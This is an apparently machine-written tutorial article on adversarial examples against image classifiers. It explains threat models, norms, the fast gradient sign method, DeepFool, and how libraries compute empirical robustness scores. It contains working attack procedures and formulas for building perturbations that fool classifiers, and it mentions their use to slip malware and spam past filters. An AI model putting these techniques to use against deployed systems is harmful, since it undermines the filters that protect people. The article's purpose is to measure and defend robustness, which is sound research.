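# Empirical robustness, loss sensitivity and detection scores: measuring how vulnerable deep models are to adversarial inputs

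## Adversarial examples and what a robustness score has to measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or different answer. In the best-known case, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels, although a person can hardly see the change. Attackers can use such inputs to get malware and spam past filters, get advertisements past ad-blockers, and make voice assistants mishear commands (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). People who build or defend a model therefore want a number for how vulnerable it is, and the several numbers in use measure quite different things.

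### A classifier and its input gradient

Take a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Each image $x$ has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, which run here from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). From these the network computes ten raw scores, one per digit, called logits and written $Z_0(x),\dots,Z_9(x)$. The predicted class $C(x)$ is the digit with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

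$$F_i(x)=\frac{\exp Z_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp Z_j(x)}$$

Suppose an image of a 3 gets a logit of 4 for "3", 2 for "8" and 0 for every other digit. Softmax then gives "3" a probability of 0.78 and "8" a probability of 0.11. The margin is the gap between the top two logits, here 2.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on an image whose true label is $y$. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}(x,y)=-\log F_y(x)$. In the example the loss is 0.25; if the image were really an 8, it would be 2.25. A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's internal weights, then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The same procedure, backpropagation, can hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The resulting vector of 784 rates is the input gradient, $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)$. A positive entry means that a little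 more ink at that pixel would raise the loss. (The notation is that of Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the description of a Python library for attacking and defending models.)

### Why small changes can do so much

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". At about the same time, Biggio and colleagues drew attention to similar attacks on other machine-learning models. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a fast way to make them.

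In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested a small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%. They found perturbations (differences between the altered and original images) that made it misclassify every training image. These perturbations had an average size of 0.058 per pixel, measured as a root mean square. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, produced an error of 5%. Testing with random disturbances therefore reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

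Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to the roughly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Suppose the gap between the logits for "3" and "8" were a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant, with every weight 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the gap by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9, which exceeds a margin of 2. If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.14. Both figures ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The harmful shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays the same.

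### Measuring the change and limiting the attacker

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change of 0.1 in every pixel of an MNIST image measures 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, while changing one pixel from blank to full ink measures 1 in all three. The first change is therefore smaller than the second in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ1. Because the choice of norm can reverse which perturbation counts as smaller, a robustness figure means little unless the norm is reported with it.

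The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the standard budgets for image models. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 steps of an 8-bit colour value) or 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Any such limit relies on the assumption that a change this small does not alter the true class, so a changed prediction must be a mistake.

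The budget is one part of the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, makes the same distinction for attacks on trained models. Restricting access gives a model only limited protection, because a black-box attacker can build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped adversarial examples among six small MNIST models, the share that also fooled another model ranged from 2% to 87%.

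Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume a white-box attacker, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it also withstands one with partial knowledge, while the reverse isn't always true. They concede that norm budgets represent real attackers only crudely. A malware author, for example, doesn't care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. They still defend the budgets because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

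### One attack, and how to count its successes

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the simplest white-box attack, and comparisons between scores often rely on it:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the input gradient once, then adds ε to every pixel whose gradient entry is positive and subtracts ε from every pixel whose entry is negative. In practice the attacker then clips the result to the valid pixel range. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, the perturbation would raise it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the largest increase possible with the same ℓ∞ budget.

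For logistic regression, a linear model, the method finds the worst perturbation in the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The loss of a deep network curves, so a single step gives only what *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls "a coarse approximation" of the best perturbation. That paper introduced an attack that takes several smaller, recalculated steps. A single step is still often enough to fool a deep network. At the same budget, a deep network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The panda picture needed an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

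Percentages like these come in two forms. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the prediction as intended. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when every input is attacked within a fixed budget. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then causes it to misclassify 235 of those 940. The attack success rate is 25%, and the robust accuracy is 705 out of 1,000, or 70.5%. Papers differ on whether an image misclassified before the attack counts as a success for the attacker, so converting one figure into the other requires checking which convention the paper uses.

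The main public record of robust accuracy is the leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel collected 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from it, all tested with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. On average, they classified 87.49% of images correctly without an attack and 53.44% with one. The most robust model scored 93.6% and 75.28%, so AutoAttack still succeeded on about one in five of the images that the model classified correctly without an attack.

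### The distance to the nearest error

Robust accuracy depends on the budget somebody picked. The more basic quantity is the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that alters the prediction for a given input:

$$\Delta(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq C(x),\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

For an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly, $\Delta(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest misclassified point. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, using the ℓ2 norm and a chosen wrong class, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses much the same formulation.

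If we knew the distance $\Delta(x)$ for every test image, we could compute robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. We could also average the distances, but the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a distance of 1 on every image, while model B has 0.2 on half of them and 3 on the rest. B has the higher average, 1.6 against 1, but at a budget of ε = 0.5, A keeps all its accuracy and B loses half.

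For a linear classifier with two classes, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights. In the digit example above, this is 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43. Deep networks have no such formula, and Szegedy and colleagues already described the exact computation as hard in general. Researchers instead gather evidence about $\Delta(x)$, and the strength of that evidence depends on where it comes from.

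A successful attack gives an upper bound on $\Delta(x)$. If an attacker finds a misclassified image at a distance of 1.4, then $\Delta(x)$ is at most 1.4, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that image. A better attack might find one at 0.9, which would lower the bound. A failed attack leaves the bound unchanged, because the attack may have been too weak to find a closer image that does exist. Attacks often fail for this reason. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to attack them.

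A proof of safety gives a lower bound on $\Delta(x)$. If it rules out any change of class within a distance of 0.3, then $\Delta(x)$ is at least 0.3, whatever attack anyone invents later. Together with the attack at 1.4, this puts the true distance between 0.3 and 1.4. A security guarantee needs the lower bound, which failed attacks can't provide, however many there are.

A score computed from gradients gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on $\Delta(x)$. Dividing a deep network's margin by the steepness of that margin at $x$, as in the linear formula, may give a figure close to the real distance. But the figure could also be too high or too low, because it uses the slope at one point and the network may bend anywhere beyond it. Sampling more points doesn't remove this problem. CLEVER, proposed by Weng and colleagues in 2018, uses gradients at many random points around the input to estimate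 a lower bound on $\Delta(x)$. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He constructed models with gradient masking, meaning that their gradients are tiny or uninformative although adversarial examples lie nearby, and showed that CLEVER's estimate for them is far too high.

The same logic applies to robust accuracy, so any figure measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true one. Adding another attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. An early version of the *RobustBench* leaderboard listed its top model at 66.58% under AutoAttack and at 66.56% after the evaluators added one more attack, a trivial correction in this case.

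### What each of the four scores measures

Empirical robustness is the average size, relative to the input, of the perturbations with which a given attack succeeds. For each image in the average, the norm of the perturbation is an upper bound on $\Delta(x)$ in that norm.

Local loss sensitivity measures how steep the loss is at unaltered inputs by averaging the norm of its gradient with respect to the input. It takes little compute because it requires no attack. It is measured in loss per unit of input change rather than as a distance, so any conclusion about $\Delta(x)$ drawn from it is an estimate of the kind Goodfellow criticised.

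Detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags. A detector is a component that labels each input as adversarial or not. Adding one doesn't change the classifier's own errors, so a model could have an adversarial example very close to every image and still have a detection rate of 99%. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector, could lower that rate.

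Detection time is how long a detector takes to raise an alarm, measured in seconds, inputs or queries. It matters most against a black-box attacker who has to query the model many times to find one adversarial example. If the search takes 2,000 queries, an alarm after 50 can stop it, but an alarm after 5,000 comes after the attacker has found the example.

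## Empirical robustness: definition and calculation

The minimal perturbation Δ(x) belongs to a single input, and empirical robustness turns it into one number for a whole model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined such a number in the same paper as DeepFool, the attack they built to estimate it. They measure Δ(x) in the ℓ2 norm, divide it by the length of the input, and take the mean over the distribution of the data:

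$$\rho_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\Delta(x)}{\|x\|_2}\right]$$

A score of 0.02 means that a perturbation whose norm is 2% of the image's norm is enough, on average, to change the prediction. A higher score means a more robust model.

Because the exact Δ(x) is out of reach for a deep network, the paper's working version replaces it with the length of the perturbation $\hat r(x)$ that DeepFool finds, and averages over a test set $\mathcal{D}$:

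$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

A successful attack can only overstate Δ(x), so the estimate on a given test set can exceed the true average but can't fall below it.

Both formulas compare the model's prediction on the altered input with its prediction on the original, regardless of the true label. A misclassified image therefore still contributes the distance to a different answer. A model that answered "3" to every MNIST image would have no adversarial perturbations, but its accuracy would be about 10%, so the score should be reported with ordinary accuracy.

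### The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Many people meet the score through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), where Nicolae and colleagues define it for any untargeted attack and any norm:

$$\text{empirical robustness}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\|x'_i-x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

In this formula, $x'_i$ is the altered version of the input $x_i$ that the attack returns, $I$ is the set of inputs whose prediction changed, and $m$ is the number of inputs in $I$.

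The DeepFool paper averages over every input in the test set, while ART averages over only the inputs on which the attack succeeded. The two averages agree when the attack succeeds on every input, as DeepFool is meant to do by running until the label changes. But if some other attack fails on 300 of 1,000 images, ART's score leaves out those 300, which may well be the hardest to attack.

Nicolae and colleagues call their score "equivalent to the average minimal perturbation" that a successful attack needs. This is true only if the attack succeeds on every input and finds the smallest change each time. Otherwise the score depends on both the model and the attack, and a different attack on the same model will usually give a different score.

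### Dividing by the size of the input

Dividing by ‖x‖ makes the score independent of units. Rescaling pixels from [0, 1] to [0, 255] multiplies both the perturbation and the image by 255, so their ratio does not change.

Dividing by ‖x‖ also makes the score depend on the length of the input, which has little to do with the model. Suppose two images both lie 1.5 from the nearest change of class, but one has length 10 and the other, which is mostly black, has length 5. Their relative scores are 0.15 and 0.30, so the darker image counts as twice as robust even though the attacker has to make a change of the same size. Preprocessing can also alter the score. Many pipelines subtract the average colour from each image before the network receives it, which leaves every distance the same but changes ‖x‖, so two people who measure the same network before and after that step will report different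 scores. The relative score is undefined for an input of all zeros.

Some definitions omit the division and report the average distance itself. The metrics code of HEART (2024), an extension of ART, does this and averages over all attacked inputs, not just the successes. If the attack returns the original image whenever it fails, each failure adds a zero to the average, and a model that resists more attacks can get a lower figure. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a library called RobustCheck, describes averages of the ℓ2 distance over successful attacks, scaled by the range of pixel values and, in one version, also by the number of pixels. This scaling keeps the score independent of units without making dark images look robust. These figures are not interchangeable without conversion, and converting relative scores to absolute ones requires the length of every image.

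### The exact answer for a linear classifier

DeepFool builds on a case that has an exact solution. Take a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, which assigns one class where $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface on which $f(x)=0$. The shortest way to a flat surface is the perpendicular, which here runs along $w$, so the minimal perturbation is

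$$r_*(x)=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \|r_*(x)\|_2=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

For example, let $w=(12,5)$, $b=-4$ and $x=(3,4)$, and ignore limits on the inputs. Then $f(x)=36+20-4=52$. The length of $w$ is 13, so the distance to the boundary is 52/13 = 4. The perturbation is −(52/169)·(12, 5), or about (−3.69, −1.54), and it moves the input to about (−0.69, 2.46), where $f$ is zero. The input has length 5, so its relative score is 4/5 = 0.8.

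A sign-gradient step, as in the fast gradient sign method, moves toward the same boundary in a different direction. It lowers both coordinates by the same ε, which lowers $f$ by 12ε + 5ε = 17ε, so $f$ reaches zero when ε = 52/17, or about 3.06. The ℓ2 length of that change is 3.06 × √2 = 4.33, and the relative score is 0.87, about 8% too high. The model and input are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the direction of the attack.

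The sign step is still the best possible attack in the ℓ∞ norm. The table lists three perturbations that each just reach the boundary, with their sizes in all three norms.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $w$: (−3.69, −1.54) | **4.00** | 3.69 | 5.23 |
| Equal steps: (−3.06, −3.06) | 4.33 | **3.06** | 6.12 |
| One coordinate only: (−4.33, 0) | 4.33 | 4.33 | **4.33** |

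The bold figures are the true minima. Each perturbation is smallest in one norm and larger than necessary in the other two, so an attack designed for one norm gives a poor estimate of Δ(x) in another.

### From a linear classifier to a network

A network's decision boundary is curved, so applying the formula once no longer gives the answer. DeepFool instead applies it repeatedly. For two classes, the procedure is as follows.

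1. Start at the original input, $x_0=x$.
2. Compute the value $f(x_i)$ and the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ at the current point.
3. Pretend that $f$ is linear with that value and that slope, and take the exact minimal step for the pretended classifier: $r_i=-\dfrac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$.
4. Move to $x_{i+1}=x_i+r_i$. If the sign of $f$ has not changed, go back to step 2.
5. Add up all the steps to get the perturbation $\hat r$.

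Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, applied to one equation with many inputs. It can also be read as gradient descent that sets its own step size. The attacker doesn't have to choose a perturbation size in advance, which matters because the score is supposed to measure how large the perturbation has to be.

For example, take the one-variable function $f(x)=x^2-1$ and start at $x=3$, where $f$ is 8 and its slope is 6. The linear approximation reaches zero 8/6 = 1.33 to the left, so the first step leads to $x=1.67$. There, $f$ is 1.78 and its slope is 3.33, so the second step leads to 1.13. The third leads to 1.008. The boundary is at $x=1$, so the three steps cover 1.992 of the true distance of 2.

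But the label has not changed. Because of the way the curve bends, every step falls slightly short, and further steps would only get closer to 1 from the same side. With networks, too, the procedure often converges to a point on the boundary without crossing it. The paper's remedy is to multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02 in its experiments. In the example, the perturbation becomes 1.992 × 1.02 = 2.032, which moves the point to 0.968, on the other side of the boundary.

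The score includes this 2% overshoot. In the linear example, it raises the distance from 4 to 4.08 and the relative score from 0.8 to 0.816. This is small compared with the other errors an attack can introduce, but someone comparing two models whose scores differ by 1% should check that both runs used the same η.

### Choosing the class to aim for

With more than two classes, the attack also has to decide which wrong answer is closest. Write $k_0$ for the predicted class. For every other class $k$, DeepFool computes the gap between the two scores and the gradient of that gap:

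$$f'_k=f_k(x_i)-f_{k_0}(x_i),\qquad w'_k=\nabla f_k(x_i)-\nabla f_{k_0}(x_i).$$

If the network were linear, the boundary with class $k$ would lie at a distance of $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest ratio, steps to that boundary, and then chooses again at the new point, so it may step toward an "8" first and a "5" next. It stops once the network predicts any class other than $k_0$.

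The class with the nearest boundary is not always the runner-up. In the digit example of the previous section, the runner-up was "8", with a gap of 2 and a boundary 1.43 away. The gap between "3" and "5" was 4, but if that gap has a slope of 4, its boundary is only 4/4 = 1 away, so the attack moves the input toward "5". An attack that always targeted the runner-up would overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary by 43% here.

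For a linear classifier with many classes, this rule gives the exact minimum perturbation. The region in which the model predicts $k_0$ is a polyhedron, a shape bounded by flat faces, and the nearest point outside it lies on the nearest face. For a network the faces are curved, so DeepFool approximates the region with a new polyhedron at each step. It must compute one gradient per class at every step, which means ten for MNIST and a thousand for the usual version of ImageNet.

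### Why DeepFool can miss the minimum

The procedure is greedy. At each step it takes what appears to be the shortest path across the decision boundary, and it never goes back to try another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation, but that in practice it finds very small perturbations, which they believe are good approximations of the optimal one.

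A case in which it fails is easy to construct. Let

$$f(x)=(x+3)(1-x)\,e^x$$

and start at $x=0$. The function is positive between −3 and 1, so the nearest change of class is at 1, one unit to the right. At the starting point, however, $f$ is 3 and its slope is +1. The function is still rising to the right before it turns and plunges to zero. The linear approximation reaches zero three units to the left, so DeepFool goes to −3, finds itself exactly on the boundary, and after the overshoot reports a distance of 3.06. The true distance is 1. Nothing in the output would alert the user, because the perturbation does change the label.

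In more than one dimension, a milder and probably more common problem is that DeepFool may miss the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the line from the original input to that point meets it at a right angle. DeepFool adds up several steps, each perpendicular to a different approximation of the boundary, so their sum may not be perpendicular to the real one. If it isn't, there is usually a point a little further along the boundary that is closer to the input.

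The paper's definition also puts no limit on pixel values, whereas the Δ(x) of the previous section requires them to stay between 0 and 1 in the altered image. A perturbation may therefore push a pixel below 0. Clipping the image afterwards restores valid values but can undo the change of label, so an implementation that clips has to check the label of the clipped image.

### Other norms

Changing the norm changes two lines of the algorithm. To measure perturbations in ℓp, DeepFool divides the gap by a different norm of the gradient, ℓq with $q=p/(p-1)$, both when it picks the nearest class and when it sets the step. For ℓ2, q is also 2 and nothing changes. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and the updates become

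$$\hat l=\arg\min_{k\neq k_0}\frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1},\qquad r_i=\frac{|f'_{\hat l}|}{\|w'_{\hat l}\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w'_{\hat l}).$$

Every pixel now moves by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method, but DeepFool works out how far to go and recalculates the direction after each step. In the linear example, it gives (−3.06, −3.06), the second row of the table.

The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose one rival class has a gap of 4 and a gradient of (4, 0), and another has a gap of 4.5 and a gradient of (3, 3). In ℓ2 their boundaries are 1 and 1.06 away, so the first is nearer. In ℓ∞ the distances are 1 and 0.75, so the attack moves the input toward the second. Remeasuring perturbations computed for one norm therefore doesn't give the score for another.

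### How software computes the score

The empirical robustness function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) runs the attack itself. According to the library's current documentation, *art.metrics*, the user supplies a trained model, a set of inputs, the name of an attack and its settings. The function takes no true labels because it only checks whether the prediction changed. The attack name must be a key in the installed version's table of supported methods.

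The library as a whole has far more attacks. Version 1.0.0 implemented seventeen, including DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, several related iterative methods, and black-box attacks that need no gradients from the model. For this score, the important difference between them is whether they are designed to keep the perturbation small. The ordinary fast gradient sign method is not. It applies a perturbation of the full size ε to every image, including images that would have changed class at a tenth of that size, so the average size of its successful perturbations mostly reflects the ε that the user chose.

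ART therefore offers a variant that searches for the smallest sufficient ε. The user sets a step size and a maximum ε. The attack tries an ε of one step, then two, then three, always starting from the original image, and stops at the first value that changes the prediction. If no value up to the maximum changes it, the attack has failed on that image.

The step size and maximum ε affect the score. In the linear example, the label changes just beyond ε = 3.06. With a step size of 0.1, the attack fails at 3.0 and succeeds at 3.1, giving a relative ℓ2 score of 0.88. With a step size of 1, it fails at 3 and succeeds at 4, giving a score of 1.13. With a step size of 0.1 and a maximum of 3, the attack never succeeds, and ART leaves the input out of its average. Nicolae and colleagues warn that sensible values depend on the range of the data. A maximum of 1 covers the full range of pixels stored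 as 0 to 1, but only a single brightness level for pixels stored as 0 to 255.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, also in the library, searches in another way. In its ℓ2 form it looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\!\Big(Z_{k_0}(x')-\max_{i\neq k_0}Z_i(x')+\kappa,\;0\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the squared size of the change. The right-hand term is a penalty that disappears once some other class leads the original prediction by at least κ, called the confidence. When the constant $c$ is small, the best $x'$ stays close to $x$ and keeps its label, while a large $c$ changes the label but may make the perturbation bigger than necessary. ART repeatedly narrows an interval to find the smallest $c$ that changes the label. κ has to stay at or near zero here because a higher value pushes the image well past the boundary and inflates the score.

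ART then measures the size of the perturbation. If the attack has a norm setting, ART uses that norm for both the perturbation and the input; otherwise it uses ℓ2. This is reasonable for one attack, but comparing scores from two attacks can be misleading because their norms may differ. In the linear example, the sign step scores 3.06/4 = 0.76 in ℓ∞, where 4 is the largest coordinate of the input, and DeepFool scores 0.80 in ℓ2. When both are measured in ℓ2, the sign step scores 0.87, so DeepFool found the smaller change in that norm despite its higher reported score.

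An attack can use the same norm as the score and still change the input more than necessary. For ℓ1, the fast gradient method, as Nicolae and colleagues describe it, spreads the change over all the inputs in proportion to the gradient. For a linear model, the best ℓ1 step changes only the input with the largest weight. In the example, spreading the change requires a perturbation of 5.23 when 4.33 would be enough, which raises the relative score from 0.62 to 0.75.

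Other libraries leave the attack to the user. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* contains a function that takes the original inputs, the altered inputs and the model's predictions for both, and applies the same formula as ART to the inputs whose prediction changed. Its built-in example alters two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), by adding 10% to every number. Only the first changes class, and the function returns 0.1. That average is correct, but the function can't check whether a 1% change would have been enough to change the prediction, so the result is only as close to the minimum as the user's attack. The code also raises an error if the norm is not a whole number. Python doesn't treat infinity as a whole number, so the function can't compute an ℓ∞ score.

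### When no attack succeeds

If the attack changes no predictions, the set $I$ is empty and the formula divides zero by zero. Libraries differ in what they return in this case.

When an attack changes none of a model's predictions, Holistic AI's code returns 0.0. The company's guide, *Metrics*, gives this meaning for 0 but also says that a higher score means a model that is harder to fool. A model that resisted every attempt therefore gets the lowest possible score, and a list sorted by this number puts it next to models fooled by almost invisible changes. The documentation of another library, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, describes a return value of −1 when no adversarial example succeeds. An average perturbation size can't be negative, so −1 can't be mistaken for a measurement, but it will still distort any average taken over several models.

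Neither Nicolae and colleagues' definition nor the current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox specifies a value for this case. With any of these libraries, it is safer to count the successful attacks separately and treat the score as undefined when there are none. The count is also useful when some attacks succeed, since an average of 0.8 looks the same in the output whether it comes from 990 successes out of 1,000 or from only three.

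## How the attack and the averaging change empirical robustness

The paper that introduced DeepFool shows how much a network's empirical robustness can depend on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored six networks with DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and also scored four of them with the slow optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The scores give the ℓ2 size of the perturbation relative to that of the input.

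| Network | Data | Test error | DeepFool | Sign method | 2013 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

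The sign method's perturbations are about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's on the four smaller networks, 13 times as large on CaffeNet and 25 times as large on GoogLeNet. The sign method therefore makes every score too high, and the factor varies enough to reverse the order of the two ImageNet networks. CaffeNet scores 42% higher than GoogLeNet with DeepFool, but GoogLeNet scores 34% higher with the sign method.

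DeepFool's figures are closer to the true values because they are the lower of the two upper bounds. But they don't show which network is more robust either. CaffeNet's true average is at most 0.0027 and GoogLeNet's is at most 0.0019, so the true values could be 0.0010 for CaffeNet and 0.0015 for GoogLeNet, which would reverse the order.

Part of the gap comes from how the authors ran the sign method. They had no general rule for choosing ε, so for each network they took the smallest ε that left 90% of the images misclassified. Every image then received the full step, even if a smaller one would have been enough. The 90% target also requires changing a slightly different share of each network's correct answers. CaffeNet already misclassifies 42.6% of the images without an attack, so the sign method has to change about 83% of its correct answers, compared with 85% of GoogLeNet's (if the wrong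 answers stay wrong). The last few percent may require a much larger ε. On some datasets, the authors couldn't get every image misclassified with this method, however large they made ε.

### How a weak attack misjudges training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attack affects conclusions about a defence. They trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples. Scores rose by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network after training on DeepFool's examples, but sometimes fell after training on the sign method's examples.

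The DeepFool paper tested the suspicion that the sign method's perturbations were too big by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training on them. The trained network became less robust as the perturbations grew. A large enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into something that really looks like a 7, and training then teaches the network a wrong label. Training on the sign method's examples also hurt ordinary accuracy, with Network in Network's test error at 21.2%, compared with 11.2% after training on DeepFool's examples.

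All of these scores were measured with DeepFool, including those of networks that had just trained on DeepFool's perturbations. A network can learn to resist one attack without becoming equally robust to others, so the gains of 40% and 50% may overstate the improvement in robustness.

In a further experiment, they trained Network in Network on the sign method's examples with a much lower learning rate and scored it with both attacks after each epoch. They divided each score by the original network's score under the same attack, so that any difference between the two curves came from how each attack measured the effect of training. The sign method exaggerated that effect and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected. A likely reason is that the network had learned to resist sign-method steps in particular. A developer who used the sign method for both training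 and testing would have reported progress after the first epoch, even though the network had become less robust.

### Attacks since DeepFool

DeepFool was the accurate attack in those experiments, but later attacks find much smaller perturbations. A minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checked whether DeepFool's perturbations have these two properties.

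When DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network were shrunk step by step, the number that still changed the prediction dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. A typical perturbation was therefore about 10% too long even in its own direction. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which is 1 for a perfect perturbation, was 0.89 on the small LeNet. It was only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10, two deeper networks. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary.

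A line search reduces the excess length with little computation by looking for the shortest perturbation in the same direction that still changes the label. It cut DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. SuperDeepFool, the attack the paper proposes, also corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the perpendicular to the boundary there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation along that perpendicular. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack starts another round from that point.

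Other attacks search for a small perturbation in different ways. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) searches for a misclassified image at a set distance from the original, then shortens the distance after a success and lengthens it after a failure. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this method to other norms. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) uses linear approximations, as DeepFool does, but is designed to stay near the boundary and close to the original image. ALMA (augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks) combines the size of the perturbation and the requirement to change the label in one objective, and adjusts the balance between them as it runs.

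The table gives the median ℓ2 size of each attack's perturbations, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The adversarially trained network learned from adversarial examples.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | ImageNet, ordinary network | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
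| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

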